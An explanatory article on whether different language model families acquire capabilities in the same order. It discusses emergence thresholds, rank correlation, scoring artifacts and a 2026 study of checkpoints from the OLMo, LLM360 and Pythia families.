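# Do capabilities emerge in the same order across different model families?

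## Model families, capabilities and emergence points

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. In the process, the model becomes able to do things that nobody programmed into it, such as adding numbers, translating words or answering exam questions. These abilities arrive at different times. For example, a model may translate single words well while it still fails at two-step sums. Many companies and institutes now train such models, using different text and methods. Whether all the models gain abilities in the same order depends on how one defines an ability, its arrival, and progress towards it.

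### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of research on English language models, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which becomes six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". The network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Pretraining repeats this over a very large body of text, usually for 100,000 to a million steps.

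Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. For one token it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−2.2, or about 11%. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, or about 9 in this example. Loss falls during training, and falls further with larger models and more text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, roughly six per parameter per token for a standard model.

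During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which can be tested in turn to see what the model could do at each stage. The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team then trained the models on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and briefly on long documents. This produced base models, which are good at continuing text. To turn them into something people can use, the team post-trained them on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, many of which a program can check. For the larger model, training the base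 model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

Those nine days matter, though they are few, because one pretraining run can lead to several finished models with different strengths. From one base, the Olmo team made a model that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Pretraining checkpoints therefore record only the first part of how a current model gets its abilities.

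A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size or version. The boundary is partly a convention. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, count Amber and Crystal as one family because both come from the LLM360 project, although Amber was trained mostly on ordinary prose and Crystal on a mixture heavy in code. Versions within a family can also perform very differently. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored 0.9% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its Olmo 3.1 successor of the same size scored 78.1%. The newer model did worse on PopQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 30.9% against 37.2%. Families are also not fully independent of one another, because developers often train a model on the outputs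 of a stronger one, so some of the similarity between two families may be inherited.

### What a benchmark score shows

From here on, "capability" means success on a defined class of tasks under stated test conditions. Researchers usually test for a capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing earns about 25%. GSM8K consists of math word problems and gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

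A high test score shows that the model can answer questions of that kind in that form, but it may overstate what the model does elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this "evaluation gap" to outdated tests, tests confined to narrow tasks, and contamination, where the test questions were already in the training text.

Low scores are harder to interpret. A model that fails GSM8K may lack fluency with numbers, be unable to plan several steps, or misread the question, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the score can't be used to tell which. Small models often score no better than chance, so noise hides the differences between them. If a model is at chance on two tasks, its scores can't establish an order between them.

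### Emergence points and progress measures

The emergence point of a capability is the first point, on some chosen measure of progress, at which a model's score passes a set threshold. Liu and colleagues use an absolute threshold, such as 80% accuracy, and take the first checkpoint that exceeds it. They also try a relative threshold, set as a fraction of the model's own best score on the task. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, require only that the score rise well above chance. The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which capabilities emerge. Suppose a model's translation score rises slowly to 40% early in training and stays there for a long time, while its arithmetic score stays at zero and then jumps to 90%. Translation emerges first if the score only has to rise well above chance, but arithmetic emerges first if the threshold is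 80%.

The emergence point also depends on test conditions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) compares models given a few worked examples in the prompt with models given extra training on the task. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the extra training made the emergence point so early that even the first checkpoint was past it.

Within a single training run, the natural measure of progress is the number of tokens the model has been trained on. Across a family, it is size or compute, and each data point is a separate model at the end of its training. The order of emergence during training and the order across a family are different questions that are easy to confuse. The figures below are invented for an imaginary family in which every model is trained on a trillion tokens.

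| Skill | Tokens read when the 13-billion-parameter model passes | Place | Smallest finished model that passes (parameters) | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 10 billion | 1 | 0.1 billion | 1 |
| Changing to capitals | 20 billion | 2 | 0.4 billion | 2 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 80 billion | 3 | 7 billion | 5 |
| Naming a currency | 150 billion | 4 | 1 billion | 3 |
| Translating a word | 300 billion | 5 | 3 billion | 4 |

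Arithmetic emerges third during the large network's training run but fifth when models are ordered by size. These orders are compatible because the large network has enough capacity for the calculation and learns it quickly, while small networks can learn the currencies with enough training but never learn the arithmetic. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers, which could explain the difference.

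The third progress measure, loss, gives some evidence of how often the two orders disagree. If scores depended on loss alone, the two orders in the table would have to agree. More tokens and more parameters both lower the loss, so a skill that needs a loss of 2.5 would precede one that needs 2.2 on either route. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which had nearly identical designs and were trained on the same English and Chinese tokens. Checkpoints were scored on twelve datasets, and on each one the scores of all three models fell along a single curve when plotted against loss. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), every model stayed at chance until its loss had dropped to about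 2.2. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports the same pattern in another family, OpenLLaMA, at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Disagreements like the one in the table are therefore probably uncommon within a family trained on fixed data, at least on tasks like these.

Loss is much less useful for comparing models across families than within one. It is an average over particular text split into particular tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one family may not be equivalent to 2.2 in another. Loss can also fail to show the order in which capabilities emerge, even where that order is of most interest. For example, the four hard datasets of Du and colleagues share the same loss threshold, so it can't be used to rank them.

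To compare finished models from different laboratories, researchers use a general capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so that even models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI publishes continuously updated scores of this kind as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, places all other models relative to these two, and counts each model's best result on each benchmark. Researchers can then look for the score at which models begin to pass a given task. However, because such a scale gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all models, it already assumes that capabilities emerge in largely the same order.

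### Where the question came from

By 2022 researchers could use small models to predict a large model's loss, with formulas that held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute, but they could not predict its abilities in the same way. Wei and colleagues collected cases of such abilities and called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". As compute increases, the score on an emergent ability stays near chance and then climbs. Researchers soon disputed whether such jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring.

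They drew on OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, among others. Their list of emergent abilities gives most tasks for only one model, so it allows fewer comparisons between families than its length suggests. The rows below combine that list with their text and their compute figures for each model. Each row also includes the next smaller model in the family, to show how wide the gap was between the two models when the ability appeared.

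| Task | Family | First size clearly above chance (compute) | Next smaller size (compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, mostly three-digit | GPT-3 | 13 billion (2.3 × 10²²) | 6.7 billion (1.2 × 10²²) |
| The same | LaMDA | 68 billion (1.2 × 10²³) | 29 billion (2.3 × 10²²) |
| MMLU, 57 topics | GPT-3 | 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³) | 13 billion (2.3 × 10²²) |
| MMLU, 26 topics | Gopher | 280 billion (5.5 × 10²³) | 7.1 billion (1.3 × 10²²) |
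| MMLU, 30 topics | Chinchilla | 70 billion (5.6 × 10²³) | 7.1 billion (8.5 × 10²¹) |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴) | 62 billion (2.9 × 10²³) |

The clearest contrast is in arithmetic, where the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA failed, although they took almost exactly the same compute to train. The MMLU results are less conclusive because the three families were tested on different selections of topics. Gopher also had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, a gap of more than forty times in compute, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in that range. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models failed at Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when given a single worked example.

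The strongest evidence that scale alone does not determine when an ability emerges comes from 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on these tasks, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, though both had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that the causes were better training data and differences in design, such as splitting numbers into single digits, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate them. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary of their survey for general readers, also notes that the scale of emergence can differ between tasks and between models. A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family later outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, and by the end of 2025 leading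 systems scored above 90% on that test.

The model families acquired capabilities at different scales, but they may still have acquired them in the same order. If LaMDA needed five times the compute of GPT-3 for every task, the two sequences would be identical, and their rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement between two orders, would be perfect. Showing a difference in order requires two tasks, both measured in both families, that the families acquire in opposite orders. The 2022 data are barely sufficient to look for such a pair. The nearest case involves MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions. GPT-3 rose above chance on MMLU but never on TruthfulQA, while Gopher rose above chance on both at the same size, which is a tie rather than a reversal. TruthfulQA's questions were also picked to defeat GPT-3.

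The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks commonly tie stronger safeguards to measured levels of capability. A test that gives early warning of a dangerous capability in one model family will do so in another only if both families develop the relevant capabilities in the same order.

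## What it means for two models to share an order

"The same order" covers claims of very different strength, so it is harder to show that two families acquire capabilities in the same order than to find one pair of capabilities that they acquire in opposite orders. The answer also depends on how researchers score the models, where they set the threshold and which tasks they include, because each of these choices can create an apparent order or hide a real one.

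### Identical sequences, partial orders and statistical agreement

The strongest claim is that two models learn every task in the same order. A single inversion, a pair of tasks that the models learn in opposite orders, refutes it. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, any of which could be inverted. No two models in the study by Liu and colleagues learned the tasks in exactly the same order.

A weaker claim is that the models share a partial order, which fixes the sequence for some pairs of tasks and leaves the others open. Prerequisites would produce such an order, and Liu and colleagues built tasks to test for it. For example, turning "child" into "CHILDREN" combines forming a plural with changing to capitals. The combined task should emerge no earlier than either simple task, but the two simple tasks may emerge in either order. These prerequisites follow from how the researchers constructed the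 tasks, and a network may reach the answer in another way.

The weakest claim is statistical agreement, where two orders resemble each other more than unrelated orders would. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis about stability across models requires only a rank correlation "significantly higher than chance". This agreement is an average over all the tasks, so a particular pair of tasks can still emerge in opposite orders in the two models.

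Models that learn tasks in an identical sequence also share an order in every other sense, but a shared partial order does not imply statistical agreement. Suppose there are three arithmetic tasks, each a prerequisite of the next, and three translation tasks linked in the same way. One model learns all the arithmetic and then all the translation, and another does the reverse. Both respect every prerequisite, yet they disagree on the order of nine of the 15 pairs of tasks. Two models can also agree closely over a hundred tasks even though one of them learned a combined task before its prerequisites. An easy test can warn of a dangerous capability only if models consistently pass the test before they acquire the capability, and high average agreement over other tasks does not guarantee that.

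### Spearman's correlation and the share of inverted pairs

Liu and colleagues calculate rank correlation with Spearman's formula. Number the tasks in the order in which each model acquires them, and let d be the difference between a task's two ranks. With n tasks and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

One model might learn five tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while in another model the same tasks rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four tasks move by one place each, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are inverted. The ranks 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 also invert two pairs, but ρ falls to 0.7 because one task has moved two places and the formula squares the distance. In the example with arithmetic and translation, ρ is −0.54. The speed of learning does not affect ρ, because the formula uses only ranks.

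If the emergence points in the two models follow a bivariate normal distribution, perhaps after rescaling, the share of inverted pairs among a large number of tasks is approximately arccos(2 sin(πρ/6))/π.

| Spearman correlation | Share of pairs inverted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.81 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

The value of 0.81 is the average correlation that Liu and colleagues report over their pairs of models. At that value, two models order roughly one pair of tasks in five differently. The 91 tasks form 4,095 pairs, so under this assumption two typical models would disagree on nearly 800 of them. A correlation can be statistically significant even when agreement is much weaker. With 100 tasks, a correlation of 0.2 is significant at the usual 5% level, although the table shows that the two models then disagree on 43% of task pairs.

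### How the scoring rule can set the order

Many tests give credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a k-token answer right with probability p^k. To score 50%, it needs p = 0.50 for one-token answers but about 0.87 for five-token answers. The task with longer answers therefore "emerges" later, even if the model is equally good at both tasks token by token.

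The delay can be large. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combines this formula with a simple scaling law. Let the loss per token of a model with N parameters be (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative. Then p = e^(−loss), and the model gets a k-token answer right with probability e^(−k × loss). A score of 50% requires a loss of 0.69/k, so the loss must be five times lower for five-token answers than for one-token answers. If α were −0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, reaching 50% on five-token answers would take 25 times as many parameters as on one-token answers.

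To explain the sudden jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose sharply. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct them, the improvement was gradual. Larger test sets also showed that the small models got a few answers right. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, and a rule that gives credit on multiple-choice questions only if the correct option gets the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the reported emergent abilities were probably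 products of the analysis, but they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

Later work supports part of this argument. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used nearly 100 public models, while earlier studies used a few sizes from one family. Several abilities thought to emerge abruptly followed smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from weaker models. Continuous scores, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, also detect weak skill that exact match misses. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), such scores make results on MMLU and several other benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.

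But some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' loss thresholds, which appeared "regardless of the continuity of metrics". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split persisted when they replaced exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models switched back and forth between ways of generalizing during pretraining, even when the score was the difference in probability between correct and incorrect answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the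 choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, which fits this evidence.

Capabilities can be put in order whichever side of the dispute over jumps is right, because a smooth curve also crosses a threshold at some point. But the steeper the curve, the less a capability's place in the order depends on which threshold is chosen. A score that jumps from 10% to 90% passes thresholds of 30% and 80% at almost the same time, while one that rises slowly may pass them hundreds of billions of tokens apart.

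Exact match can also make families look more alike than they are. Liu and colleagues use it for all their tasks, whose answers range from a single letter to a whole French word, capitalized and reversed. Answer length depends mostly on the task, so it would delay the same tasks in every family and raise the correlation between them. Differences in how families split text into tokens lower the correlation. If one family writes a three-digit number as one token and another writes it as three, the second needs a per-token accuracy of about 0.79 instead of 0.50 to get half its sums right. Arithmetic would then appear later in the second family even if the two were equally accurate per token.

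### Thresholds and short tests

A relative threshold is a fraction of each model's own best score, so a model can pass it without ever having the capability. In the invented example below, the absolute threshold is 50% and the relative threshold is half the model's best score. Emergence points are in billions of training tokens.

| Model and task | Best score | Passes half of its best | Passes 50% |
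|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, arithmetic | 20% | 15 | never |
| Weak model, plurals | 90% | 60 | 65 |
| Strong model, arithmetic | 94% | 200 | 205 |
| Strong model, plurals | 98% | 40 | 41 |

Both models acquire plurals before arithmetic under the absolute threshold, but the relative threshold reverses the order for the weak model. This happens only because the weak model passes a threshold of 10% in arithmetic early and then hardly improves. Liu and colleagues propose this explanation for their finding that models agree much less under relative thresholds.

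Absolute thresholds also have a weakness, because the same score is easier to reach by guessing on some tests than on others. On a test of 12 true-or-false questions, a model that guesses will get more than half right about 39% of the time and more than 80% right about 2% of the time. On a task where the model must write out a word, guessing will almost never reach either threshold. A low absolute threshold therefore tends to put true-or-false tasks too early in the order.

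The number of questions matters even when guessing is impossible. Many of the tasks Liu and colleagues use have between 5 and 30 questions. With ten questions, exceeding 80% means getting at least nine right, and a model whose true success rate is 70% will do so about 15% of the time. Since the emergence point is the first checkpoint above the threshold, one lucky result can make a capability seem to emerge earlier than it did. One variant of their method reduces this risk by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three consecutive checkpoints. Short tests can also miss a weak skill. A model with p = 0.50 gets about 3% of five-token answers right, so it will score zero on a test of 20 such questions more than half the time.

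### Tasks that a model never acquires

Most models finish training without acquiring every task, so researchers must decide how to rank the tasks that remain. Liu and colleagues treat them as tied for last, as if the model had acquired them all just after its last checkpoint. Tied tasks each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two models' ranks.

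This choice can produce high agreement between models that have little in common. Suppose two models are tested on ten tasks, and both acquire the same five but in exactly opposite orders. The five failures share rank 8 in both models, and ρ comes out at 0.72. Without the failures, it would be −1. The 0.72 reflects the fact that the same tasks are hard for both models, but it doesn't support the idea that they learn things in the same sequence.

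Alternatively, a study can leave out any task that one of the models never acquires. This avoids the inflated agreement but discards the cases where one model learns something the other cannot, which may be the most important differences between them. A careful study would report ρ both ways, along with the number of tasks that only one model acquired.

Ties also arise because checkpoints are far apart. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 per model, so the 91 tasks can be recorded as emerging at only about 20 different points. If a model acquires two tasks between one checkpoint and the next, nobody can tell which came first. The test for prerequisites only requires that a simple task emerge no later than the combined one, so it counts such a tie as a success and is easier to pass when checkpoints are sparser.

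### How a wide range of difficulty raises agreement

Every model probably learns to copy a word before it learns to solve competition mathematics. A study that includes many pairs of skills that differ this much in difficulty will find high agreement between models, even if the models have little else in common.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and every model acquires all the easy ones first, but the orders within each half are unrelated between models. With many tasks, ρ between two models will still average 0.75. If there are three equal groups instead, and models agree only on the order of the groups, ρ averages 0.89. For g equal groups, the average is 1 − 1/g².

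An overall correlation of 0.81 could therefore arise if models shared only a rough sorting of tasks into two or three levels of difficulty, or if they shared a finer order that measurement errors blurred. Separating these possibilities requires comparing tasks of similar difficulty, for example by computing ρ again within each group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, similarly recommends controlling for task difficulty before claiming that an ability is emergent. The closer two tasks are in difficulty, however, the more easily noise can swap them, so this comparison needs longer tests and more frequent checkpoints.

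### How well two runs of one recipe agree

Training the same model twice produces two somewhat different orders, because the runs start from different random parameters and usually see the text in a different sequence. A correlation between families is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well repeated runs of the same model correlate. If repeated runs correlate at 0.85, two families with the same underlying order should also correlate at about 0.85, and an observed 0.81 would leave very little difference between the families to explain. If repeated runs correlate at 0.98, the same 0.81 would mean that the families differ considerably.

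Early evidence suggested that baseline agreement between models is high. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained four small GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and tested them on 67 points of English grammar, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. A model was correct on a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. After 10,000 training steps, the four models' scores were already very highly correlated. Changing the training text had a larger effect than changing the seed, though the effect shrank as training went on. *Language acquisition* (2023) likewise reports that GPT-2 models learn a set of grammatical phenomena in a consistent order.

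However, Choshen and colleagues correlated scores at the same stage of training, not emergence points. Two runs could have similar scores on every point of grammar and still cross a threshold in different orders, especially where several scores are close together. Grammar is also only a small part of what models learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much more variation when they timed the emergence of single skills in ten runs of each of several small Pythia models. Some runs learned to continue a repeated sequence much later than others, and at the smallest sizes some never did.

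*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) comes closest to providing a baseline on the tasks of Liu and colleagues. The researchers trained four 254-million-parameter models with the same architecture on the same 100 billion tokens of text. Three of the models had first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data, each on a different kind, such as logical derivations or sorting problems. Although the models differed only in this brief first stage, the rank correlations between their emergence orders ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. Each comparison covered just 10 to 15 tasks, and the researchers ran each condition once, so they could not separate the effect of the symbolic data from chance. With 14 tasks, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.93, which is too wide to show whether models from different families agree less than models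 trained almost identically.

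## The order in which skills appear during pretraining

Outside researchers can use published checkpoints to measure directly when a model acquires each skill. Liu and colleagues did this in April 2026 with models from four families, in the most direct test so far of whether families share an order. They found an average rank correlation of 0.81 when they defined emergence as reaching a fixed score, but about 0.5 when they defined it as reaching a fraction of the model's own best score.

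### Earlier evidence from images and grammar

Researchers had already seen a shared order in other neural networks. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many copies of image classifiers and of one text classifier, and recorded which examples each copy got right as training went on. Copies that started from different random parameters learned the examples in much the same order. So did networks of different designs, though stronger networks went on to learn examples that weaker ones could not. The shared order vanished when the researchers used artificial images designed to remove it, or shuffled the labels at random, so it depends on the data as well as on the network.

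In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on the same text, each with a different random seed. For each copy, they ranked language tests by the training step at which the copy reached 90% of its final accuracy. On the 64 tests where every copy ended above chance, the average correlation between two copies' orders was 0.74. This is a useful baseline for comparing model families because the copies differed only by random seed. Accuracy on nearly all the tests began to improve within the first 300 steps, so the skills that came last had been improving slowly from the start.

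Size and overall performance also affect how closely two models' strengths and weaknesses match. Choshen and colleagues compared GPT-2 models of two sizes on points of grammar and found that their patterns of strong and weak scores were most similar when their average performance was equal. The correlation was then above 0.9, and it fell as one model's average rose above the other's.

### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

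Liu and colleagues propose that language models follow an implicit curriculum, an order of learning skills that arises even though nobody sorts the training text by difficulty. They break the idea into three hypotheses. The first, compositional ordering, is that a task emerges no later than any task built from it. The second, cross-model stability, is that the emergence orders of two models correlate better than chance. The third, representational alignment, is that tasks that produce similar internal states in a model also have similar learning curves. Only the second compares models directly, but the first would give model families a reason to agree, since the same dependencies between tasks would apply to all of them.

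The models came from four families. The Allen Institute for AI supplied OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion. The LLM360 project supplied Amber and Crystal, both with 7 billion. Pythia, the oldest family, was made by the research group EleutherAI for studying training, and its models had 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. These add up to nine models, as Liu and colleagues state, but their main table of correlations includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and so contains 45 pairs instead of 36. Dropping it changes the mean correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82.

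All the models were tested on the same 91 tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. The simple tasks included copying letters, forming plurals, translating single words, naming capitals, doing short sums and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Some of these tasks came from a 1976 collection of cognitive tests for people. The composite tasks chained such operations. The prompts contained worked examples.

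The checkpoints came from the first trillion training tokens. Their reported spacing is roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Pythia's training ended at 300 billion tokens, so its models had less time to learn the harder tasks.

### The order the models shared

With a threshold of 80%, tasks that emerged early in one model tended to emerge early in the others. The typical order was roughly as follows.

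| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying, and simple pronoun questions | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Switching between capitals and small letters | b → B |
| Changing the form of a word | run → running |
| Translation and other tasks that need knowledge | hello → bonjour |
| Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many composites | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 → 28 |

Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, all far above chance. On these tasks, two models from different developers agreed almost as well as two models from the same developer. The average correlation was 0.82 for the ten pairs within a family and 0.81 for the 35 pairs across families. If OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 count as one family, the averages are 0.83 and 0.81.

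Differences in training text also had little effect. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber and the code-heavy Crystal, and 0.92 between Crystal and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

Size made more difference than family. The average correlation was 0.88 both for pairs of models with at least 7 billion parameters and for pairs with fewer than 2 billion, but only 0.75 for pairs with one model from each group. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M. Even within OLMo-2, the smallest and largest models correlated at 0.72, while the largest correlated at 0.93 with OLMo-3. Choshen and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar. However, two of the three small models were Pythias, which also trained on fewer tokens, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of shorter training.

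The average correlation of 0.81 probably overstates how well models agree on the order in which they learn the tasks they do acquire. Twelve of the 38 composites require the model to write a word backwards, and Liu and colleagues note that scores on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If both models in a pair fail all twelve, these tasks tie for last place in both orders. A correlation of only about 0.71 across the other 79 tasks would then produce the overall 0.81, assuming there are no further ties. At 0.71, two models would order about a quarter of task pairs differently.

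Random variation between training runs shifts the figure in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues had one training run of each model, so some of the disagreement between families would probably also appear between repeated runs of the same model. Baherwani and colleagues' repeated runs included the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the smallest model in this comparison.

### Composite tasks and their components

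If compositional ordering always held, no composite task would emerge before one of its components. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 cases (71%) fit this rule. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one component, which they call a weak inversion, and in three it emerged before both, a strong inversion. They list 38 composites and do not explain why there are 76 cases.

The rule is therefore not universal, but it holds far more often than expected by chance. If a composite and its two components emerged at unrelated times, without ties, the composite would emerge last in a third of cases and first in another third. In fact, the rule held in 71% of cases, and the composite emerged first in 4%. Some of the difference comes from ties, which count as fitting the rule.

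All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and the design of the tests may explain them. The simple task gives the model a phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. Some composites are also easier than they look. "Hello" and its Spanish translation, "hola", both start with "h", so a model can answer correctly without knowing any Spanish. One-letter answers are also easier to match exactly, so a composite can pass the threshold before the component it supposedly depends on.

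Such cases weaken the evidence for composition, but they don't show that the models skipped a prerequisite. They also show that an easy test can provide no early sign of success on a harder task, even one built from the easier task.

### Predicting a learning curve from internal states

To test representational alignment, Liu and colleagues collected prompts from each task that the model answered correctly, then averaged the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The resulting list of numbers is called the task's function vector. They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and estimated it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

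They tested this on 26 composites. The estimated curves matched the real ones well, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. The average error ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the estimate was almost perfect for translating French into English capitals, with an R² of 0.99, but much weaker for English into French capitals, at 0.51.

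R² here is the squared correlation between the two curves, so an estimate can have a high R² if its curve has the right shape but the wrong height. This happened when the researchers used only simple tasks to make the estimates. For the smallest Pythia model, R² rose from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average error grew from 20 to 30 points. Across all the models, the error grew by 13.5 points on average. The learning curves of composites evidently share something that the curves of simple tasks lack.

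These results show regularity within each model, but not that one family's learning curves can predict another's, because every estimate draws on other tasks in the same model. The method also needs correct answers to compute a function vector, so it can reconstruct the history of a skill the model has but cannot forecast one it still lacks.

### Why relative thresholds give a different answer

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other definitions of emergence, using 36 pairs drawn from nine models. Each pair shared 93 to 107 tasks, more than the 91 in their main description.

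| A task emerges when the score | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| exceeds 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| exceeds 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| reaches half of the model's best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Two models with a correlation of 0.08 learn nearly half of task pairs in opposite orders, which is close to what unrelated orders would give. Both of the lowest correlations under relative thresholds come from the same pair of models, Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B. Under the fixed 50% threshold, these two models had a correlation of 0.72.

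The researchers suggest that relative thresholds mislead because a weak model can pass them without being able to do the task, whereas a fixed threshold marks the point where the underlying computation starts to work. Every model reaches 80% of its best score no later than the checkpoint where it sets that score, so the researchers are wrong to add that a strong model may never meet its relative threshold.

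The published correlations allow a partial test of this explanation. If the problem came from comparing weak models with strong ones, models of similar size should agree about as well under relative thresholds as under fixed ones. The table below averages the correlations by size, where "small" means fewer than 2 billion parameters and "large" means at least 7 billion.

| Pairs of models | 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 80% of the model's best | Drop |
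|---|---|---|---|
| Both large (15 pairs) | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Both small (3 pairs) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| One of each (18 pairs) | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Pairs of unequal models agree least under relative thresholds, as the explanation predicts. But agreement drops nearly as much between two large models, so a difference in strength can account for only a small part of the drop. Size is only a rough guide to strength, since the largest Pythia model was trained on far fewer tokens than the OLMo models.

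Tasks that neither model ever acquires may explain more. Under a fixed threshold, they all tie for last place, which raises the correlation. Under a relative threshold, each gets a place in the order, even if its score never rises above a few percent. Noise largely determines which checkpoint reaches 80% of such a low score, so these tasks are scattered through both orders and lower the correlation.

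The result from *Language acquisition* fits this account. Its 48 copies of GPT-2 reached a correlation of 0.74 even though the study used a relative threshold of 90% of final accuracy. The study excluded tests on which the copies did not end above chance, and it smoothed the learning curves before determining when the copies learned each test. Both steps remove the kind of noise that comes from tasks the models never learn. The comparison is imperfect because copies of a single model should agree more closely than models from different families.

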